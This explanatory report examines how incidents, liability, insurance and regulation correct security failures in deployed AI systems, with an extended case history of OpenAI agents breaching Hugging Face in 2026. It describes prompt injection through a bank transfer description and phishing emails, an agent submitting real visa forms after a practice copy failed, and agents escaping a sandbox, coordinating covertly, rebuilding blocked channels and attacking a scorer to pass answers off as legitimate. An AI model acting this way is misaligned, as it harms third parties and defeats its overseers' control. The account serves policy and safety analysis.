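# How incidents, liability and regulation correct security failures in deployed AI systems

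## Security failures in AI systems and the steps by which they are corrected

A security failure in an AI system occurs when an outsider, or the system itself, breaches the limits that the system's operator or the owner of another computer has set on who may use what. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that read and produce language. A system is deployed once an organisation uses it for real work. Many are now AI agents, which take actions through software tools, such as running code, sending email or moving money.

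When an AI system's security fails, several forces push its makers and users to do better: the trouble and expense of the incident, lawsuits, regulators, investors, insurers and the loss of customers. All of these take time to work, and people disagree about whether they take effect before very large losses occur.

An incident is an event in which a security failure occurs while a system is in use, whether or not anyone is harmed. A near miss is an event that could easily have become a harmful incident but did not. Some definitions are narrower. The OECD, whose definition of an AI system underlies the European Union's AI Act, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm follows, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). That definition excludes near misses, which people can also learn from and which do much less damage.

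### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and control incidents

In *AI Incident Management*, a talk for the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed sorting incidents by whether the AI is the object of an attack or the subject that causes the harm. Their "subject" category covers both criminals misusing a model and models going wrong with no criminal involved. It helps to separate these two cases because different people can prevent them, and doing so gives three kinds of failure.

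Attackers target an AI system or the data it holds. They may copy customer records, or the model itself, using methods that work on any software, such as logging in with a stolen password. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer such simple methods to elaborate ones designed against a particular model, though the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024.

Language models are also open to an attack specific to them, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them. The attack works because the operator's instructions and the material to be processed both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish them, which also makes the flaw hard to fix. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the app of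 Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the target €0.02 and writes an instruction in the transfer's description field. When the target later asks the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant retrieves the records, the model treats the description as an instruction, and the assistant delivers a convincing fraudulent message inside the bank's own app. The attacker never needs access to the target's phone. This was a demonstration by a company that sells protection against such attacks, but criminals are trying the technique too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found fraudulent emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

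In an attack with AI, the criminal is the system's user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used the company's Claude models to break into an online software provider and, from there, take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

In a control incident, an AI agent takes a significant action that breaches the limits its operator set, without being instructed to and without an attacker's involvement. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Hoefer (2026) recounts an example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic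 was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. As in several of the control incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, the model was under test and had no customers at the time.

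"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent wires money to a thief because it is following an instruction hidden in an email, that is an attack. If it makes the same transfer of its own accord, that is a control incident. The difference matters for the repair, since screening incoming email would not prevent the second transfer. One event can also be of two kinds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, so the event was an attack on Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

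Many researchers would classify control incidents as safety problems, because they think of security as protecting a system from outsiders and safety as keeping the system from harming them. The distinction probably matters little to the owner of a server that an agent has entered.

### Who decides and who pays

The developer is the company that trains a model and supplies it. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations, and the user is the person or organisation that uses that product. In the Bunq test, the bank was the deployer and the account holder was the user. One company can be both developer and deployer. Third parties are people or organisations affected without having chosen to be involved, such as the State Department in the visa case and the people whose records those 200 organisations held. Those people had probably never heard of the software firm or the model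 used to rob it.

Much of the debate about correcting security failures arises because these parties do not bear the costs in proportion to their power to prevent them. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one who made the decision, as with smoke from a factory. Suppose a travel agency runs an AI booking assistant that can read its customers' card details. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a breach, which would cost the agency $1 million and its customers $9 million. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $300,000 a year. It prevents $1 million a year in expected losses across the agency and its customers, so it is well worth buying overall. But the agency's share of those losses is only $100,000. Buying the safeguard would leave the agency $200,000 a year worse off, so a manager who calculates the agency's return correctly will reject it.

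Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies are rarely liable for what a leak of email addresses or card numbers costs the people affected, and so may rationally ignore those costs when deciding how much to spend on security. Such companies tend to raise that spending sharply only after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone suggest that this is also because managers think an attack is unlikely or would cost little. A manager who underestimated the danger can learn from the first breach, but experience does much less to make a company account for other people's losses, because most of the loss from later breaches still falls on them.

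*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, calls for public investment in security measures that an individual AI company cannot justify commercially, because some attackers are states. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services and, as they disclose, could profit if others followed their advice, but the economic argument does not depend on trusting them.

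### Six steps from failure to correction

Correction after a failure can be set out as six steps:

1. The failure happens.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone traces its cause.
4. A cost reaches a party able to prevent a repeat.
5. That party makes a fix.
6. The fix spreads to others with the same weakness.

An Instagram case from 2026 shows most of these steps. Meta, which owns Instagram, had an AI-assisted support tool that could send password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the system did not properly check that the email address a user gave was the one on the account. Anyone could therefore have the reset link for someone else's account sent to their own address. They could then take over the account unless its owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires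 a second proof of identity besides the password.

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, cites an official listing in Maine that puts the start of the hacks around 17 April. Meta discovered them on 31 May, about 44 days later. Detection can take longer, or never happen. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers searched their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Even when a company detects a breach, the people affected may not find out. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

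The cause of a security failure can be disputed, as it was in the Instagram case. In its letter, Meta blamed an ordinary bug in a separate piece of code and maintained that the AI tool itself worked properly. Security researchers called it prompt injection, CybersecAsia reported. A proper check on email addresses would fix the problem if Meta is right, but the chatbot may remain open to other forms of persuasion if the researchers are. Published screenshots show someone simply asking for a code to be sent to a new address, with no hidden instruction, which fits Meta's version somewhat better. Failures in AI agents are even harder to trace. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that such failures unfold over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, in conditions that may never have arisen in testing. EU law requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but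 an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may have started before the oldest surviving entry.

The next step is a corrective signal, a consequence of the security failure that gives someone a reason to prevent another one. The signal works only if it reaches a party with the power to prevent the next failure. A person who loses an Instagram account bears the full harm and can switch on two-factor authentication, but cannot repair Meta's code. After a control incident, the signal may reach nobody. Fischer and Presta observe that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, and that no clearly responsible party can be found when an AI system acts by itself. Negligence suits are a separate legal route and have their own obstacles.

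Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the hacks, without waiting for a court. It also cancelled the outstanding reset links and undertook to repair the address check before any relaunch. Switching a product off is the fastest fix, and it is practical when the product is a support tool rather than the company's whole business. Other fixes can appear complete when they are not. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI believed it had closed off a channel its agents were misusing and resumed training, but two days later the agents had rebuilt the channel by another mechanism.

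The last step, applying the lesson to other systems, is usually the least visible. Meta said it was reviewing similar recovery tools across its own platforms. Other companies with support chatbots that can reset passwords had to notice the news and work out for themselves that it applied to them. How quickly a fix spreads depends a good deal on where the software runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until the owner of each machine replaces it. Owners are often slow to update. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Gekker and colleagues list cost, distribution, integration and organisational capacity among the factors that delay existing fixes.

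The correction lag is the time from a failure, or from the first warning of it, to a fix that is in wide use. Counted from the failure, it is the sum of five delays:

*correction lag = time to detect + time to trace + time for a cost to arrive + time to fix + time to spread*

The sum is a simplification because steps can overlap. A company that expects a lawsuit may also act before one arrives, as Meta perhaps did, almost eliminating the third delay. If any step never happens, the lag never ends. The longest delay matters most. A security team that cut the time needed for the Instagram fix from one day to half a day would have saved only half a day out of 45. Losses grow during the lag. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, or about 460 for each day that the hacks went unnoticed, although its Nebraska letter describes that state's count as an upper bound because some of the resets may have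 been genuine.

### Correction after harm and duties before it

Lawsuits, fines and lost customers come only after someone has been harmed, and the remaining steps must then follow before the failure is corrected. The advantage is that nobody needs to foresee the danger. A company that knows it will pay for its failures can look for the cheapest way to avoid them, and it usually knows its own systems better than an official does.

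Security standards, compulsory testing and licensing require companies to take precautions whether or not anything has gone wrong, so in principle they can prevent even the first loss. This works only if the people who write the rules guess correctly where the danger lies. Companies that would never have had a breach also have to pay for the precautions.

A duty to report incidents applies only after an incident, but it can apply before anyone is harmed or a court is involved. Reporting can help others who run similar systems detect the same failure and adopt a fix sooner.

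The EU's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents and duties to take precautions against them. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, legislators have postponed the main requirements on how to build and run such systems until 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. The reporting duty therefore takes effect at least sixteen months before those precautions become mandatory.

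The US federal guidance of October 2026 lists ten sensible but voluntary practices, including giving an agent only the access its task requires and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway. That month, the White House's AI task force said that companies must disclose and remedy incidents, but its statement specified no penalty for failing to comply, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

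## Four views on whether correction comes in time

Because few precautions are compulsory yet, correcting AI security failures depends heavily on what happens after each one. Some people expect existing feedback from incidents, customers, courts and regulators to keep losses tolerable. Others think it could do so if the law changed who pays. A third group expects companies and governments to do little until a major loss forces them to act. A fourth wants compulsory precautions because the worst losses might be too large to learn from. These positions overlap. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a prominent advocate of compulsory precautions, also wants victims to keep their right to sue.

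### Ordinary feedback is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, leaving institutions time to adjust, and think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant.

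Their argument separates new AI methods, such as a better language model, from the products that companies build on them and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption requires people to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but a more durable part of the argument is that organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because the mistakes are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed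 antibiotics. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Slow adoption matters because the losses from a flaw depend on how widely the system has spread by the time someone fixes it. Suppose a fix takes six months. Use of the system will grow by about 40% in that time if it doubles every year, but 64-fold if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, the number of early victims will be a poor guide to the total.

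Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI systems gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with more serious decisions.

They give the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as an example of learning from an accident. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. This case was close to ideal because everyone could see the failure at once, a regulator already had authority over the market, and most of the damage reversed itself the same day, whereas a theft of medical records can't be reversed.

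Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that careless companies lose business is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They think that safety helped cause these outcomes. Four companies are too few to establish much, though, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence, while US developers of language models don't need a comparable licence.

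The two authors expect market forces to be adequate in many cases and want regulation to fill the gaps, industry by industry, so "ordinary feedback" in their sense includes a good deal of law. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, citing examples that include steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. They hold that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety.

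They also acknowledge that the argument could fail. Social media companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Data breaches probably belong with social media, since a victim of identity fraud can seldom tell which company lost the data. They add that very rapid adoption could prevent regulators from intervening until it is too late. And if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and bankrupting the company afterwards would do little to repair the damage.

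Events in 2026 cast more doubt on another of their premises, that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment and not from development. The Anthropic model that filed visa applications with the State Department had no customers yet, so slow adoption did not protect the department. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defences work best in the systems under attack. To stop fraudulent email, for example, they would improve email filters and train staff instead of restricting what a model may write, because a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. By the same reasoning, the department's website should have been harder for any automated program to use. That may be sound advice, but it puts the burden of the developer's failure on the target.

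If they are right, the next few years will bring a series of mostly modest security failures, companies that handle them badly will fall behind their competitors, and organisations will be slow to give AI agents control of anything critical. The two authors name the adoption rate of new applications as a key number to watch.

### Feedback is enough if the law changes who pays

Others accept that companies respond to costs but think the law currently lets too many of those costs fall on other people. If the law made the travel agency described earlier pay for its customers' losses as well as its own, the same calculation would show that buying the safeguard leaves the agency $700,000 a year better off. The manager would then buy it, without any official needing to know anything about booking assistants.

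Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so the prospect of a lawsuit justifies spending only $200 million a year on precautions. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes narrowing the gap by having courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have turned out far worse. Cristian Trout has analysed how much insurance could help.

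Insurance appeals to this group because it can work before anyone is harmed. An insurer that would have to pay for a breach has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover those that give an AI agent unrestricted access to their systems. The company then pays for a risk through this year's premium instead of a court judgment several years later. This depends on the insurer being able to tell careful companies from careless ones.

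Some supporters of liability doubt that it is enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it "a vital tool" but thinks it is insufficient alone because the incentives are misaligned. Amodei, whom he quotes, wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let compliance with the regulations shield companies from lawsuits. However, Amodei would keep the existing negligence standard, under which a company pays when it fails to take reasonable care. Weil and other reformers want strict liability for at least some AI harms, so that a company would pay however careful it had been.

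On this view, what happens over the next few years depends on judges and legislators. If they leave the law as it is, companies will keep underspending on security wherever other people bear the loss, even after several breaches. If they change it, insurance premiums and contract terms should shift well before anyone can measure a fall in losses.

### Correction comes only after a major loss

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found many prompt injection flaws in commercial products, doubts that companies read the evidence correctly. He explains why in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted and endorsed on his blog in December 2025.

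The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. Wright (2025) recounts in *Normalization of Deviance* that NASA officials knew the O-rings had a problem and repeatedly approved flights anyway. On an unusually cold morning, a seal failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

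In Vaughan's account, the officials for the most part followed their procedures, yet gradually came to accept a risk that they would have rejected at the start. Engineers first found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. But the shuttle had come back safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. Somewhat worse damage on a later flight then seemed only slightly beyond what they had already accepted.

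A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If every flight had carried a one-in-thirty chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been about 44%. Even with a one-in-ten chance, it would have been about 8%.

Rehberger sees AI companies making the same mistake. Language models do not consistently follow their instructions, especially when an attacker supplies some of the text they read, yet companies increasingly let model output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies then relax the checks or stop asking a person to approve each action because, in Rehberger's words, "it worked last time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

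Treating past success as evidence of safety is arguably a worse mistake with AI than it was with the space shuttle. Every shuttle flight put the O-rings under stress, so every safe flight was at least weak evidence that they would hold. A million ordinary requests to a bank's AI assistant provide no evidence that it can resist prompt injection if none of them contained an attack. Attackers also choose when to strike, and they have the most reason to do so once the assistant can move enough money to justify the effort.

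This reasoning also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will extend trust gradually. They find this reassuring because a system has to behave well at each stage before it gets more power. But if an attack is unlikely at the early stages, good behaviour there shows little about how the system will cope with one later.

Willison had worried that people might not care about prompt injection without "headline-grabbing examples" of it doing real economic harm. Some companies do act on a demonstration. Bunq secured its assistant after the €0.02 test, without waiting for a real attack. But a bank has unusually good reasons to care about fraud, and many deployers will never commission such a test.

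People who hold this view often appeal to history. O'Reilly's *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When* cites the 2008 financial collapse, which led to tighter bank regulation, and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which led to safety improvements across the industry. A list of disasters that led to reform cannot show that reform requires a disaster, because it leaves out the dangers that people dealt with before a disaster happened. The Three Mile Island accident also caused no immediate deaths, but it was frightening and expensive enough to bring about reform.

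The record of 2026 fits this view only in part. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Yet the attack was one of two developments that persuaded him to call for slower progress, and it prompted other developers to search their own records. But eleven weeks after his call, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

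If Rehberger is right, companies will keep letting AI agents do more without approval as long as nothing terrible happens, then change course abruptly after a loss that makes the news. This prediction is hard to refute unless someone says in advance how large the loss must be, because its defenders could say that any loss that didn't change behaviour was too small.

### The worst losses need rules in advance

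Amodei worries about a failure so large that learning from it afterwards would be little use. His September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

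Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing what such agents could do and gave no probability that they would do it, so a 2027 without such an attack would not show that he was wrong.

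Slow institutions are a large part of Amodei's case. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a lawsuit over an AI model takes three years, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times before the court rules. The lesson from the case might still apply to the newer models, but they could do much more damage before the ruling.

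On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements for frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter essay, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describe how they would work:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
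2. Government agencies, or outside firms that they license, would test these models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do, to check that safety practices work as described.
4. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build later ones.
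5. A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators are especially relevant to control incidents because they would cover models that have no customers yet. Parekh considers the power to block training the most far-reaching idea in the proposal, since it comes close to requiring a licence to train. Some milder duties already exist. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results.

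The waiting period would limit how many times a year a company could use its newest model to build a better one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most four to six rounds a year, however fast the work became. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a company from immediately using a new model to build the next.

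The newspaper took the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands. The difference also illustrates why Amodei wants a law. Constantin quotes him as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits three months alone could lose its lead. A wait that binds every company puts each at less of a disadvantage. VandeHei and Allen report that he wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh points out that they proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

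Amodei does put some faith in a kind of market pressure that doesn't require anyone to be harmed first. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates tell them this. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the benefit doesn't justify the extra speed.

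Anthropic's recent conduct is some evidence that a company can correct itself without a disaster. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious. The issues had also presumably existed for some time, even though Anthropic takes pride in its caution.

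### Sacks's objection and the risk of badly aimed rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", a term that usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. He objects that large companies are asking for rules that start-ups cannot afford. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He thinks the plan would fail altogether for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses.

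A $5 million assessment is trivial for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion but crippling for one with revenue of $10 million. A small firm that adapts 50 models for 50 clients might have to pay for 50 assessments.

Legislators can exempt small companies, and some bills apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden of regulation, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, which few companies can build, so its effect on start-ups depends largely on whether the law would treat a customised copy of one as a new model. Exemptions also carry a risk because, as AI safety advocates point out, people can download smaller models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

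When Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That accusation does not settle whether the rule is a good one, because a rule that benefits Anthropic could still prevent a catastrophe. But it gives legislators reason to be wary of letting the company choose the details, such as the capability level at which the rule takes effect.

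Sacks preferred to let the companies slow down voluntarily. In September he had told Amodei to go ahead (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*), and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that safety was the companies' responsibility, not Congress's. This position is more hands-off than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want regulators to step in where markets fail.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei from the other side. He agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and calls the present arrangement a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. He wrote in September, before Amodei outlined a law with government testing and the power to block a training run, which answers part of the objection.

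Legislators who act in alarm may also pass badly targeted laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warned that members of the incoming Congress wanted "heavy-handed" AI regulation, and he urged a lighter approach directed at core concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, if developers made their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers would train their own models. As a historical example, they cite nuclear power, which they think a public backlash badly stunted. The Three Mile Island accident led to better safety practice, but it also contributed to that backlash, which many regard as an overreaction.

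Rules can address the wrong fault even when nobody panics. After the Instagram hacks, a legislature that accepted prompt injection as the cause might have required chatbots to screen for hidden instructions. If Meta's account was right, that law would not have addressed the actual fault. People who write rules before an incident have to guess what will go wrong. Compulsory assessments and embedded evaluators partly avoid both problems because they require someone to look for dangers without prescribing a particular fix, though evaluators can also look in the wrong place.

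### The questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. Do people see the failures? Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to give itself away while the stakes are still low. Rehberger thinks that companies mistake a lack of attacks for security. A company may also have no known incidents because it has not looked.

2. Can anyone repair the flaws they find? If engineers can reduce prompt injection but not eliminate it, then neither a lawsuit nor an insurer can make a company buy a cure. They can only push it to limit what its AI agents may do, which also limits how useful the agents are.

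3. Does the cost reach those who can prevent the next failure? Advocates of new liability rules think that existing law leaves too much of it with third parties. Narayanan and Kapoor think that markets will often provide enough incentive, with regulation to fill the gaps. If they are wrong about that, companies could see every failure clearly and still have little reason to act.

4. Do regulators act in time? This is awkward for Amodei as well as for his opponents. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, any bill would have to survive a possible presidential veto, and an agency would then need staff and testing methods. The period in which he fears an internet-wide botnet begins about two months after Congress convenes, so on his own forecast even a good law might come too late.

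5. Do small losses come before large ones? If losses grow gradually, each one serves as a warning, and the main uncertainty is how bad a warning has to be before people respond. If one loss dwarfs everything before it, companies and governments could learn every lesson from earlier incidents and still be unprepared. Amodei fears a jump of this kind, from an attack that did almost no economic damage to one that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, within about a year.

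## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach, from attack to lawsuit

OpenAI, Hugging Face and two outside research groups have published accounts of the July 2026 breach, so the dates of the steps towards correction are unusually precise. The table counts days from 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended. The last column shows whether each event changed how OpenAI worked or only opened a process, such as an investigation, that may change something later.

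| Date (2026) | Days from 13 July | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | −48 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices around this time | No wider response |
| 27 June | −16 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity | The test continues |
| 5 July | −8 | A second alert reveals a serious internal breach | OpenAI repairs one service and resumes testing |
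| 9–13 July | 0 | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | 3 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Information for others |
| 20 July | 7 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible | Changed conduct |
| 21 July | 8 | OpenAI announces this publicly | Information for others |
| 25 July | 12 | OpenAI stops all work with the main model involved | Changed conduct |
| 4 August | 22 | The press reports a letter from 15 state attorneys general | Opened a process |
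| 18 August | 36 | OpenAI announces a training pause and new safeguards | Changed conduct |
| 24 August | 42 | Alabama announces a subpoena | Opened a process |
| 26 August | 44 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Information for others |
| 6 September | 55 | The press has reported a Californian investigation by this date | Opened a process |
| 9 September | 58 | US senators write to OpenAI | Opened a process |
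| 28 September | 77 | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Changed conduct, but the link to the breach is unclear |
| 29 September | 78 | An advocacy group sues | Opened a process |
| 30 September | 79 | OpenAI says it has notified 100 third parties, and the press reports a federal probe | Information for others; opened a process |
| 16 November | 126 | California sues | Opened a process |

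### Missed warnings

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

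The problem began during training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents could not finish their tasks without files they had no access to. They started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at about that time, but the leaders who handled the later alerts did not understand its significance.

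On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness it had found and told the software's maker. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents regained internet access through a different weakness.

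The decision of 27 June looks much like the complacency Rehberger describes, which comes from a long run without accidents. If anything it was worse, because the responders had direct evidence of agents doing something they were not supposed to do. They seem to have treated it as a technical nuisance. The repair of 5 and 6 July was more serious, but it removed only one route and left the agents with the same reasons to look for another.

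OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, uses "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting fault.

### The attack

Once the agents could reach the internet again, those working on separate tasks pooled what they found. They used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a separate study of the agents' behaviour by the research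 organisations METR and Redwood Research, done at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents that had posted some 70,000 messages to one another, of which about 700 agents took part in the attack.

METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get information about the automated scorer, not to steal the answers to the test, as news reports commonly said. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems properly, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers as legitimate. But OpenAI explains that its own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached an answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

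The difficulty of some tasks also contributed. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents judged the others' behavior unethical and declined to join in. Others had similar doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to.

### How OpenAI found out

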